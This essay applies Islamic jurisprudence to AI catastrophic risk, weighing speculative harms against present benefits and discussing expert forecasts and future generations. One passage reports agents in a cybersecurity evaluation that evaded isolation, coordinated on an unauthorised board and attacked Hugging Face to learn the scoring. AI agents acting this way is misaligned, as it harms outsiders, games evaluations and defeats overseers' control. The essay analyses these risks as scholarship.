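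The best reply is that a possibility has to rest on some evidence. There is a little evidence for the stranger's warning about the food, since snakes exist, the food was unattended, and the stranger may have seen something. The sorcerer offers only his own claim. Article 73 of the Mejelle makes the same distinction between the dying man and the healthy one.

Another reply is that baseless possibilities cancel out. Paying the sorcerer might enrage a rival, who would then destroy the world, and the town has no more reason to fear one than the other. This reply is less useful for AI, because the possible harms of caution are not baseless. Some people may die if a ministry delays a useful medical system, and the ministry must weigh that risk too.

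Under 'Abd al-Jabbar's argument, a merely possible harm requires people only to inquire, and they may find that there is nothing to fear. For example, the town could ask the sorcerer for a demonstration.

The medieval Maliki jurist Ibn al-'Arabi also urged moderation. Kamali reports that Abu Zahra drew from him the condition that the evil should be one that the Qur'an or the Sunna identifies as evil. The sorcerer's case would still meet this condition, since mass killing plainly qualifies, but the condition would prevent a mufti from blocking something merely because he dislikes it. Abu Zahra admitted that accepted Maliki doctrine does not require this condition.

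None of these replies specifies how much evidence a possibility needs before it no longer counts as fanciful. This seems to be a gap in the theory, and a jurist who applies the theory to AI has to use judgement to set the threshold.

### Where AI belongs on the scale

The ruling depends on the act and the harm. If a company sells a model that can design pathogens to a customer who has said he wants to start an epidemic, the case is the same as selling weapons to people at war, and a jurist can forbid it without a new theory. An ordinary chatbot that helps with homework very rarely leads to serious harm, so offering it is like digging a well in a safe place. The difficult case is building systems that their makers may be unable to control, because nobody knows how often that leads to disaster.

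Shamsuddin proposes that jurists use statistics for questions of this kind. They would collect data on how often a lawful act leads to a forbidden result, test whether the two are really connected, and interpret the answer in light of the law's purposes. This could help with harms that happen many times, such as a model giving dangerous instructions when somebody tries to trick it, because testers can count how often they occur. Human extinction has no past cases to count, so the method cannot help with it.

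Expert forecasts are the main substitute. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked some of them how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely the same outcome is to result from people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the second figure should have been lower. The researchers evidently did not have precise probabilities in mind, and a jurist should not treat these figures as measurements.

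Severin Field's smaller survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, gives no probability of disaster, but 78% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least worried experts tended to know the least about the arguments. Only 21% of all those surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

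In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone who had done very well in earlier forecasting contests, gave 0.38%. Months of debate hardly moved either group. In 2025 the institute checked their short-term predictions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. For example, an AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but the superforecasters had given about a 2% chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts about 9%. People who did better on the short-term questions were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction, so a jurist cannot use those results to decide whom to believe about it.

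All these medians are far below one half, so a jurist who treats every possibility below one half as fanciful would have to dismiss the danger of extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think the numbers should be given no weight. They argue that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory, and that human extinction caused by AI has neither, so forecasters have only their personal impressions to go on. They add in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread slowly enough for ordinary safeguards to keep up.

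Their argument about probabilities is strong. If it is right, these forecasts do not amount to what the jurists call well-founded conjecture. But it equally undermines any claim to know that the chance is negligible. The prediction about safeguards now looks more doubtful, given the United Nations panel's warning that capabilities are outpacing them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes no side on how likely a loss of control is, but engineers can examine each of the three conditions for it separately. An incident in July 2026 bears directly on one condition, the tendency of AI systems to undermine human control. AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated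 on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

This is good evidence that large numbers of agents can coordinate without permission and attack outsiders in pursuit of a goal. Before it happened, a sceptic could reasonably have called that scenario speculative. It does not show that the agents wanted power or meant to hurt anyone, or that they could have held out against people determined to shut them down. They were also taking a hacking test, so breaking into things was close to what their developers had trained them to do. One incident does not establish how often agents behave like this.

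Strong evidence for each step would not necessarily make the whole chain probable. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, and a jurist thinks each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. He has a preponderant belief in every step, but the chance of all four is 0.8^4, or about 41%.

On present evidence, unauthorised behaviour by AI agents is an established harm of limited size. There is real evidence that catastrophe is possible, but a jurist could not claim a preponderant belief that it will happen based on these forecasts.

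A jurist who follows Abu Hanifa and al-Shafi'i on credit sales will probably act only on the smaller harm. One who follows Ibn Ashur on public affairs, or who thinks that article 74 excludes only baseless possibilities, will count the catastrophe too. The second position seems to suit AI better, because Abu Hanifa and al-Shafi'i were defending a private sale whose worst result was a loan at interest.

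### When experts disagree

Jurists have always relied on experts, asking a physician whether fasting would endanger a patient or an appraiser what a damaged house is worth. When experts contradict each other, a jurist must look for a reason to trust one over the others rather than pick the answer he likes.

The most obvious reason to prefer one expert over another is that the first knows more about the question. A researcher who has spent a career on image recognition is an AI expert, but may never have studied whether an agent would resist being switched off. Field's finding about unfamiliar arguments suggests that such gaps are common. But people who already fear AI are more likely to choose safety research as a career, so a jurist who listened only to specialists in catastrophe would hear from a more worried group than the field as a whole.

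A maxim of evidence prefers the witness who affirms something over the one who denies it, because the first may have seen what the second missed. So if one engineer saw a model switch off its monitoring and another did not, the jurist should believe the first. The maxim does not work for forecasts, because an expert who predicts extinction has not seen anything that is hidden from an expert who doubts it.

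Jurists also ask what a witness stands to gain. Kamali notes that the schools accept the testimony of a father, son or spouse against each other but not in each other's favour. By analogy, a company's assurance that its own model is safe should count for little, and for less than its admission that the model is dangerous. Veiga reports that the warnings of September 2026 came from within the AI industry, including from the chief executive of Anthropic. Such warnings may also advertise how powerful the product is, or invite rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. That is a fair reason to discount general statements about the future of humanity, but a weaker reason to discount a detailed account of a failure, which outsiders can check.

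Experts often disagree about less than it first appears. Two engineers may differ completely about the risk of extinction and still agree that nobody can currently guarantee that a certain model will follow instructions. That agreement may be all a jurist needs to judge whether the model should be connected to a power grid.

When the disagreement affects the decision, a mufti can give a conditional answer, as muftis often do when they lack the facts. He might rule that releasing a model is forbidden if competent, independent testers conclude that it would probably help someone cause an epidemic, and that withholding the model from those testers is forbidden in the meantime. The engineers then have to supply the facts.

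## Feared mass harm weighed against present benefits

A danger that is likely enough to count may still not be worth preventing if prevention means giving up too much. A ministry that delays a powerful AI model also delays any medicines the model would help find, and some patients will die waiting. Jurists have several rules for comparing a feared harm with a benefit, and these rules sometimes lead to different conclusions.

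### Harm before benefit

The best-known rule is that averting harm takes precedence over securing benefit (dar' al-mafasid muqaddam 'ala jalb al-masalih). The usual proof text is Qur'an 2:219, which says that wine and gambling bring people some benefit but that their sin is greater.

If the maxim were an absolute rule, it would forbid almost everything. 'Izz al-Din ibn 'Abd al-Salam observed that pure benefits are rare, since people have to toil even for food and shelter. He therefore praised people who accept a lesser harm for a clearly greater benefit, and those who give up a lesser benefit to avoid a clearly greater harm. He thought that sensible people usually agree on this, and that when they disagree, it is often about whether the harm or the benefit is greater.

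'Izz al-Din's opinion matters because he did more than anyone before him to make benefit a usable legal concept. Sheibani (2020) explains in *Innovation, Influence, and Borrowing in Mamluk-Era Legal Maxim Collections* that earlier jurists had discussed benefit mainly in their chapters on analogy, while he put it at the centre of his legal philosophy. She also shows that his student al-Qarafi copied many of his maxims without naming him, so the two should not count as independent authorities when they agree.

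'Izz al-Din's view is compatible with the maxim if preventing harm takes priority only when the harm is greater than or about equal to the benefit. The verse on wine supports this reading because it compares the size of the sin with the size of the benefit. *Framework for Harm Elimination in Light of the Islamic Legal Maxims* describes the same approach to property. If an owner's use of his land hurts his neighbours, jurists compare his gain with their loss and can stop him if the loss is greater.

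Modern muftis also recognise limits to the maxim. In *Legal Maxims (qawāʿid fiqhiyya) in Yūsuf al-Qaraḍāwī’s Jurisprudence and Fatwas*, Shaham (2020) studies the influential Egyptian mufti al-Qaradawi (d. 2022), who listed three. A small harm is forgiven if it secures a great benefit, a temporary harm is bearable if it guarantees a permanent benefit, and nobody should give up a secured benefit for fear of an imagined harm. An AI company could cite the third limit against almost any regulation, but it would first have to show that the harm is only imagined.

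A mufti has wide discretion in applying the maxim. Al-Qaradawi cited it to support vaccinating children against polio and to forbid Palestinian citizens of Israel to stand for the Israeli parliament, although he allowed Muslims in Western countries to take part in politics. According to Shaham, modern jurists mostly treat maxims as guidance and do not think a maxim alone can decide a new case.

In a chapter that al-Haj (2025) translated in *Weighing Between Evils and Goods*, Ibn Taymiyya allows a bad act for a greater benefit only if there is no other way to get it. He held that a starving person should eat carrion, because the food will certainly help, but he rejected impure medicine, because other treatments might work and the cure was uncertain. Al-Haj comments that this was probably right for medieval medicine, but that insulin and some antibiotics now work so reliably that the ruling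 may change. By the same reasoning, the case for accepting some danger from medical AI should grow stronger as evidence grows that it saves lives.

Ibn Taymiyya also noted that people call rain in a drought a mercy, even though some will use the crops to strengthen their injustice. This is a good argument for keeping a useful AI model that a few people misuse for fraud, but not for keeping one that could help someone start a pandemic, because a pandemic might kill everybody, which no tyrant could do with a good harvest.

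### Ibn Ashur's five criteria

Ibn Ashur thought that 'Izz al-Din and al-Shatibi had come close to explaining when an act counts as a benefit or a harm but had not identified the test. He proposed five criteria:

1. The benefit or harm is definite and regular. Breathing fresh air is a benefit that hurts nobody, and burning crops simply to destroy them is purely harmful.
2. The benefit or harm is so evident that sensible people would acknowledge it and consider the opposite side negligible. Someone who rescues a drowning person may catch a chill, but this hardly matters.
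3. Nothing else can replace one side. Wine gives people courage and helps them forget their troubles, but good advice and poetry can do the same, whereas nothing can undo the harm.
4. The two sides are equal, but a further consideration supports one of them. If a vandal has to pay for what he destroyed, he loses as much as the owner gains, and justice favours the owner.
5. One side is definite and the other is indefinite.

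Ibn Ashur seems to have meant these as alternatives, so an act needs to meet only one. He ranked the third below the second and above the fourth, which suggests that the list runs from strongest to weakest.

The fifth criterion bears most directly on AI. Ibn Ashur illustrated it with the Prophet's ban on proposing to a woman who already has a proposal from another man. Taken literally, the ban would let a suitor she disliked block all other proposals. Malik therefore applied it only after the couple had agreed on a dowry and were satisfied with each other. Until then, the first suitor's loss is indefinite, but the woman would definitely be worse off if no one else could propose.

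By this criterion, a hospital that uses AI to find tumours has a strong case against a ministry that fears AI could cause human extinction, because the hospital can point to patients it has treated, while the ministry has only forecasts.

The criterion of irreplaceability supports the ministry, because nothing can undo extinction, but a narrower model that only reads scans may provide some of the benefits of a powerful general one. This criterion also ranks higher, if the list does run from strongest to weakest. However, Ibn Ashur called the harm of wine obvious, and the danger of extinction is not obvious. The example of the suitor also fits imperfectly, because it concerns a private loss from which a man can recover. Ibn Ashur wanted governments to prevent even unlikely harms when the danger threatened the whole community.

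### Definite benefits and speculative harms

AbuTaleb and colleagues, writing for the Yaqeen Institute, an American Muslim research organisation, propose a method for weighing the benefits and harms of AI. They distinguish conflicts between two benefits, between two harms, and between the benefits and harms of the same technology, and consider the last kind the most common. In their method, a scholar should know the law's purposes and maxims, check which legal category the technology belongs to, understand how it works in practice, consider its long-term consequences and set priorities. Each step has classical roots, but they acknowledge that the list is modern. They exclude clearly forbidden acts from this weighing, because no benefit can justify them.

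They give four factors for setting priorities. Issues that affect whole communities come before those that affect individuals, and threats to life come before matters of convenience. An AI system is less urgently needed if something else can do the job. The fourth factor is certainty: "Definite harms take precedence over speculative benefits."

AI catastrophe is a speculative harm weighed against definite benefits. Here the authors lean towards caution. They hold that preventing harm comes first when an AI application poses significant risks, even if people lose its benefits, and that Islamic law may block a path to greater harm before that harm is immediate or certain. But they do not say which should take priority when scope and severity favour one side and certainty favours the other.

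AI's present benefits differ in rank. AbuTaleb and colleagues report that the largest models can detect cancer more accurately than experts, which helps to protect life. AI can also search large collections of legal texts for precedents that a scholar might miss. It can answer religious questions for Muslims who live far from any qualified scholar, and many of them would otherwise have no guidance. Yet AbuTaleb and colleagues class easier access to religious information as an embellishment, the lowest of the three tiers.

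If the benefit is an embellishment or a convenience, the scope and severity of the danger together seem enough to outweigh the certainty of the benefit, provided that there is some evidence for the danger. Few people would accept even a small chance of mass death so that students could get homework help faster. Cancer diagnosis is a harder case because lives are at stake on both sides, so severity no longer separates the two as clearly. The catastrophe would affect more people, but the benefit to patients is more certain.

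Letting certainty, scope and gravity offset one another, so that a wider or graver harm needs less certainty, is more reasonable than always putting one factor first. If certainty came first, no danger, however large, could outweigh a small definite benefit until it was nearly certain, and if scope did, anyone could stop anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Weighing the factors together is close to multiplying the size of a harm by its probability, though a jurist need not put numbers on either.

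The authors forbid AI systems to issue fatwas independently, partly because people might gradually stop consulting scholars and beliefs might drift. They invoke the principle of blocking the means against these harms, even though the harms are uncertain. This suggests that they would accept letting a feared mass harm outweigh present benefits, since they have already put an uncertain harm to a whole community above a benefit that some people enjoy now. In that case, however, they considered religion itself to be at stake and the benefit to be only an embellishment.

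The definite benefits of AI are also easy to overstate. If a government delays the next generation of models, hospitals keep the systems they already have. Patients lose what the new models might have done for them, but that benefit is speculative, like the feared harm.

### A worked example

Suppose that delaying the release of a new AI model by two years would result in 2 million deaths that its medicines would have prevented. The delay would also lower the chance that the model causes human extinction from 5% to 4%. The world has 8.2 billion people. The figures for the model and the delay are invented.

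A government that minimises expected deaths counts each percentage point of extinction risk as 82 million deaths. The delay is justified if it cuts the risk by more than 2 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.024 percentage points. A cut of one percentage point is about forty times that threshold.

A jurist who ignores any risk that falls short of preponderant belief would reject the delay, because he would give a 5% risk no weight and the delay would sacrifice 2 million people without a reason he recognizes.

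A patient may have a 20% chance of dying during the two-year delay of a new drug that would certainly cure him. If he cares only about his own survival, he will reject the delay. Without the delay, he has a 95% chance of living. With it, he must survive both the illness and the model, so his chance is 0.80 × 0.96, or about 77%. Even if the delay removed the whole risk of extinction, his chance would be only 80%.

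A government that counts only its own citizens might side with the patient. Suppose it governs 50 million people, who would receive all the new medicine. Then 2 million of them would die because of the delay, while cutting the risk by one percentage point would save an expected 500,000.

| Whose deaths count, and how | Without delay | With delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, by expected deaths | 410 million | 330 million | Delay |
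| Everyone's, ignoring risks below preponderant belief | None | 2 million | No delay |
| Those of the 50 million citizens, by expected deaths | 2.5 million | 4 million | No delay |
| The patient's own | 5% chance | About 23% chance | No delay |

The facts about the model are the same in every row, so the answer depends on whose lives count and how likely a danger must be before it counts.

A jurist who ignores any harm below preponderant belief would also have to ignore the patient's 20% chance of dying if he considered that patient alone, because it is below one half. The 2 million deaths count under this rule only because, among so many sick people, it is practically certain that a large number will die. The rule also produces an abrupt change at one half. At a 49% risk of extinction, the jurist would still reject the delay, although the expected deaths would be about 4 billion, while just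 above 50% he would take the danger fully into account.

The calculation of expected deaths has a weakness too, because no forecast is precise enough to detect a change of 0.024 percentage points, and a delay could increase the danger, for example by letting a more careless company get ahead. The government therefore needs a reason to think the delay would help, such as a specific test that engineers could complete in that time.

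Ibn Daqiq al-'Id (d. 1302) would have doubted such calculations. In a passage that al-Haj quotes, he writes that reason alone cannot know the number, size and rank of benefits and harms, and that revelation sometimes ranks one of two seemingly equal things above the other. 'Izz al-Din was more confident in reason. He advised jurists to judge worldly benefits and harms by reason, as if the law had not mentioned them, and said their conclusions would almost always match it. A jurist who follows Ibn Daqiq al-'Id could still use the arithmetic as evidence, but not as the deciding factor.

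It would also be wrong to dismiss the patient's loss as a private harm he must bear for the public. The usual examples of that principle involve income or work, and 2 million deaths are a public harm too. The government should first look for a milder measure. If letting supervised hospitals use the model's medical functions during the delay saved 1.5 million of the 2 million people, the delay would need to cut the risk by only about 0.006 percentage points.

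The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a secular argument close to the patient's. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day and that AI far more capable than humans might cure ageing and disease. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 after a success, launching such a system at once raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to about 33% if success added only 20 years.

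In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive. He said in a LessWrong discussion of the paper that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered. Under many of his assumptions, it is best to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds any such argument for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

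The comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A heart patient decides about his own body, but a few companies and governments would decide about AI for everyone, including healthy people with little to gain. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that people who value only their own survival should accept greater risks than humanity as a whole should. An elderly ruler or company owner who hopes that AI will cure him is therefore a poor judge of what risks the public should take. Even when a man risked only his own body, al-Ghazali would not let him cut off a gangrenous hand without being certain of a cure.

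### What irreversibility adds

A patient's death is as irreversible for him as extinction would be for humanity, but people who survive a bad decision can correct it. If the government in the example delays the model and finds after six months that the danger was not real, it can end the delay. About 500,000 people will have died by then, if the deaths are spread evenly. If it releases the model and the danger was real, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. The government therefore has a reason to choose the delay even when the expected deaths on the two sides are equal.

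Al-Qaradawi's limits on the maxim partly support this reasoning. He accepted a temporary harm for the sake of a permanent benefit, and a two-year delay is temporary. But he required that the benefit be guaranteed, and no delay can guarantee humanity's survival.

Counting only expected deaths may also understate the loss. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a paper on the economics of extinction risk, suggests that extinction is intuitively worse than the loss of all the individual lives, because human history and heritage would be lost as well. For a Muslim jurist, that loss would include the practice of Islam. The same concern applies to a permanent loss of control over AI, though less strongly, because people would survive.

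The risk of irreversible harm does not justify every delay. A government may find it hard to end a ban once officials and rival companies depend on it. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. A fixed end date, or a test that ends the delay if the model passes, would make it easier to treat the measure as temporary.

### The mosque closures of 2020

In 2020 most governments closed mosques to slow the spread of COVID-19, giving up a definite religious good to prevent deaths that nobody could count in advance. Even the two holiest mosques, in Mecca and Medina, closed to worshippers. In Morocco the Supreme Council of Ulama, a state body of religious scholars, ordered all mosques to close and told people to pray at home. *A Precedent for the Unprecedented* (Schriber, 2021) reports that protesters in Fez and Tangier demanded that mosques reopen. The police arrested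 a preacher, Abu Naeem, for a fatwa on YouTube that rejected the state's religious justification.

The case for closure relied partly on al-Shatibi's view that the congregation is a complement to worship. Euchi (2022), in *Collective Social Awareness of COVID-19*, adds that the Malikis class it as strongly recommended and that a prayer is valid without it.

Scholars disagreed about mosque closures. Euchi describes opponents who held that Muslims must worship publicly whatever the consequences. The opponents could also have argued that everyone who normally prayed at a mosque would certainly lose congregational prayer, while nobody could say whether a particular gathering would infect anyone.

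The Moroccan historian Ahmad al-Nasiri had made a similar argument about quarantine in a work published in 1895. His interest began in 1879, a plague year, when he heard a group of jurists discussing what Christians did about epidemics. He thought no text settled the question, so he weighed the benefit against the harm. He considered the benefit neither certain nor probable, because rulers exaggerated the danger and people in quarantine fell ill anyway. He considered the harms definite. Quarantine ruined trade, and he feared it would weaken ordinary people's faith and encourage them to imitate Europeans. He concluded that Islamic law forbade it, although he agreed that people should avoid infected areas and take medicines that doctors approved.

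Al-Nasiri weighed a doubtful benefit against definite harms, the same pattern as Ibn Ashur's fifth criterion. He went wrong mainly because he misjudged the facts. Quarantine can slow an epidemic even if some of the people in it fall ill, because they infect fewer others. As Schriber notes, another jurist could use the same method to reach the opposite conclusion. Someone weighing a delay to AI could make al-Nasiri's mistake by assuming that a precaution is useless because it sometimes fails. Still, al-Nasiri was right to ask whether the precaution works and what harm it does, and an AI ministry should have to answer both questions.

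The mosque closures are a useful but incomplete precedent for AI. They show that jurists will give up a definite and valued good before they know how many people would otherwise die. However, COVID-19 was already killing people in 2020, and doctors could observe how it spread. Worshippers could also pray at home, whereas a patient may have no substitute for a drug that does not yet exist. The precedent therefore supports delays that cause expense or inconvenience better than it supports delays that lead to deaths.

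### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics think the comparison directs attention to the wrong danger. AbuTaleb and colleagues mention China's use of facial recognition in persecuting Uyghurs, and the use of AI to identify human targets in Gaza and Ukraine. These harms are certain, and many of the victims are Muslims. Under the paper's rule on certainty, there is a strong case for putting these harms first.

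The objection is common outside Muslim writing too. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes a complaint from the global South that wealthy countries are busy "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", and gives the example of online disinformation in Kenya. The complaint is partly about whose interests count, since people who already suffer from AI may have no say in deciding which dangers matter.

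Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the premises of the objection that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI causes now. Its premises are that such talk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate public debate while they call for self-regulation, and turns the attention of companies and politicians to the future.

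They find the evidence for the first two effects weak. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the growing fear. Even if fear did attract investment, some of the money could help solve present problems. Executives signed a well-known statement on extinction risk, but so did academics, politicians and people from civil society. These replies are reasonable, though one of the authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk.

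*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated what AI might do.

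The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

One result partly supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment found no such effect.

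This is fairly good evidence that a few headlines do not make the public care less about present harms. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a minister has limited money, staff and time in parliament, and might use them on preventing extinction even if voters still worry about surveillance. The experiments also tested the effect of reading five headlines once, not years of news coverage.

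*From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper from the European think tank CFG, gives the critics some further support. It argues that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about nearer harms such as job loss. A campaigner who talks only about extinction may therefore fail to prevent either kind of harm.

Present and future dangers also overlap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts chose the three areas of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power, with 23.5%. Both are doing harm now and could do far more later. A ban on letting AI choose human targets without supervision would protect civilians in present wars and keep weapons away from systems that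 their makers cannot reliably control.

A jurist does not have to rank these harms before condemning those already happening. Using AI to persecute a minority or deliberately kill civilians is clearly forbidden, so weighing does not apply, and a government can stop doing it without taking money from research on catastrophic risk. Priorities matter when the same inspectors or funds could go to either problem. A ministry with one team of inspectors might reasonably send it first to a police system known to be sending innocent people to prison, unless developers are about to release an untested model.

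## Extinction and people not yet born

The comparison between a delayed medicine and a lower risk of extinction included only the deaths of people now alive. Extinction would also prevent anyone from being born afterwards. A jurist has to decide whether this is a further loss and, if so, whose loss it is.

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to compare a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everybody. With today's population of 8.2 billion, the smaller war would leave 82 million survivors. If deaths are the only loss, the larger war is about 1% worse. Parfit thought it was very much worse, because the survivors of the smaller war could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time.

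### Loss of life or end of lineage

The protection of life covers the deaths that extinction would involve. The obvious category for the descendants who would never be born is the protection of lineage, but Ibn Ashur complained that scholars had used this term without explaining it. If it means keeping procreation from stopping, he classed it as a necessity, equivalent to protecting lives, because the species would otherwise die out. If it means knowing who a child's parents are, he placed it in the lower tier of needs. He wrote that the community requires people to exist but has no pressing reason to know that one person is the child of another.

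The usual evidence for this purpose fits the second meaning better. Al-Ghazali inferred the purpose from the penalty for adultery, and adultery makes paternity uncertain without reducing the number of births. For the first meaning, Ibn Ashur cited Qur'an 29:29, where Lot accuses his people of approaching men and "cutting off the way". Some commentators understood this phrase as cutting off reproduction, but others thought it meant robbing travelers on the road, so the verse is weak support on its own.

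Al-Shatibi argued in *al-Muwafaqat* that some acts, including eating, trade and sex between spouses, are optional for each person but obligatory for people as a whole. A man may abstain from any of these at a given time, but if everybody abstained, people would be abandoning a necessity. Hashemi and Jamali likewise write, in a 2015 article on how the Qur'an preserves offspring, that no society can survive without offspring.

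An AI system that killed everyone would violate both purposes, so a jurist would not have to choose between them. The choice would matter if AI caused extinction without killing anyone. Suppose someone used AI to design a virus that made every human permanently sterile and did no other harm. The last people would die of old age about a century later. Nobody's life would be shorter, so the protection of life in its ordinary sense would not apply, but Ibn Ashur's first meaning covers this outcome.

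Classifying a harm under life or lineage could also affect its rank. Kamali reports that life comes ahead of lineage within the necessity tier. A company whose medical model might increase the risk of mass sterility could therefore argue that its patients' lives take priority over other people's descendants. The best answer is Ibn Ashur's view that the two purposes are equivalent, though a jurist who keeps the traditional order need not accept it.

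Numbers also matter differently under the two purposes. Every death is a separate loss of life, so ten deaths are worse than one, whereas the continuation of the species is a single good that the community either keeps or loses. Ibn Ashur's account gives a strong reason to prevent extinction, but that reason does not become a trillion times stronger if a trillion people might otherwise have lived.

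### Furber on duties to later generations

Muslim environmentalists had raised the subject of extinction by 1997, when Khalid warned in *Ecology, Sustainability & Future Generations* that greenhouse gases could "take us through the dinosaur experience to extinction". He appealed to the idea that human beings are God's representatives on earth and its custodians (khilafa). *Modern Technology, Preventive Ethics, and the Human Condition* starts from the same idea in taking up the philosopher Hans Jonas's question of why anyone should have obligations to future generations. Custodianship is a good reason not to wreck the earth, but it gives a jurist no measure of how much the living must give up.

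Musa Furber, a mufti who trained in Damascus and at Egypt's national fatwa office, asked in *Obligations to Future Generations* (2012) whether Islamic law recognises duties to later generations. He also asked who owes these duties and to whom, and how to settle conflicts between them and the needs of the living. He drew mainly on Ibn Ashur for the purposes of the law, on al-Shatibi for reasoning about consequences, and on the conduct of the Prophet and the first caliphs.

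Furber found most earlier Muslim writing on the subject unconvincing. One group of authors cited Qur'an 41:10, which says that God measured out the earth's sustenance for all who seek it. Furber objected that the verse reports what God did and contains no command. He was more persuaded by Mawil Izzi Dien, who pointed out that when the Qur'an says God made the earth "for you" (40:64), it does not restrict "you" to one generation. But neither argument establishes how much a generation must leave behind.

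Furber's own case begins with Ibn Ashur's general purpose of the law, which is to preserve the order of the community through the soundness of the human species. This purpose presupposes that humans exist, as do others, such as passing on the religion and increasing the number of its scholars. Furber admits that Ibn Ashur never listed human existence as a separate purpose, but he thinks the others imply it.

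This argument is weaker than it looks, because a purpose can presuppose something without requiring that it always exist. The rules of medicine, for example, presuppose sick people but do not require that there always be some. Furber has a stronger argument when he quotes Ibn Ashur on procreation, because there the survival of the species is itself the thing to protect.

To turn the purpose into particular duties, Furber uses al-Shatibi's rule that a jurist must consider where an act leads before ruling on it. He sees two difficulties. The first is that al-Shatibi's examples concern direct and immediate consequences. In one, the Prophet decided not to rebuild the Ka'ba on Abraham's foundations because the people of Mecca had only recently left unbelief. Furber therefore looks for cases that consider longer-term consequences. The Prophet declined an angel's offer to crush the Meccans who had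 persecuted him, hoping that their descendants would worship God alone. Abu Bakr, the first caliph, had the Qur'an collected into one volume after many who had memorized it died in battle, and 'Uthman, the third caliph, sent out standard copies so that later Muslims would not disagree about the text.

The second difficulty is probability. Furber reasons that the further off a generation is, the less likely it is to exist. At some point it is more likely not to exist than to exist, and then even its necessities no longer take priority over the embellishments of the living.

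If each generation has a 99% chance of being followed by another (an invented figure), the chance that the 69th generation from now will exist is 0.99^69, or just under one half. If a generation lasts 25 years, a jurist who acts only on preponderant belief would not count people born more than about 1,700 years from now.

Furber's argument was about saving oil, water and other resources, and it works less well against preventing extinction. Extinction in this century would remove the next generation, whose existence is otherwise close to certain. The chance that distant generations will exist also depends partly on what people do now. If neglecting the danger makes those generations unlikely, that would be an odd reason to neglect it.

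Furber then asks who can benefit from these duties. He observes that the protection of life applies to people who exist and hardly applies to people who only might exist. He still thinks it more logical to include everyone who may come to exist, and cites a saying of the Prophet that every child is born with a sound natural disposition. Because the saying is about children who are born, it is a good reason to treat all of them alike but does little to show that anybody has a claim to be born.

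One of his questions applies especially well to the gradual loss of human power. Muslims who settle in a place where pork is the only food may eat it to stay alive. He asks whether they are also obliged to change their situation so that their grandchildren do not need the same exemption. If they are, a hospital that relies in an emergency on an AI system its doctors cannot check should also train doctors who can manage without it.

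Furber thought that most duties to later generations were collective. In the English abstract on the Tabah Foundation's site, he wrote that the law already has the fundamentals, but they are "not developed enough to shed light on these issues". He left it to specialists to decide how far into the future the duties extend.

### Umar's farmland

Furber's most useful precedent is the caliph Umar's treatment of the Sawad, the rich farmland of southern Iraq that Muslim armies conquered under him in the 630s. The soldiers expected to divide the land among themselves. Qur'an 8:41 sets aside a fifth of the spoils for God, the Prophet and people in need, and Muslims understood the rest to belong to the fighters. The Prophet had also divided land at Khaybar among his men. Umar let the army divide the movable goods but left the farmers on the land and taxed them, so that the revenue would support Muslims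 in his own time and later. In one report that Furber quotes, Umar argued that dividing the land among those present would leave nothing for those who came after.

Several companions of the Prophet objected. Abu Yusuf (d. 798), a Hanafi judge who wrote a book on land tax, names 'Abd al-Rahman ibn 'Awf among them and Bilal, the Prophet's muezzin, as the fiercest. They asked how Umar could take what God had given them by their swords and hold it for people who had not fought, and for those people's sons and grandsons. 'Ali, 'Uthman and Talha supported Umar. He also consulted ten leading men of Medina and told them he had frontiers to guard and garrisons to pay.

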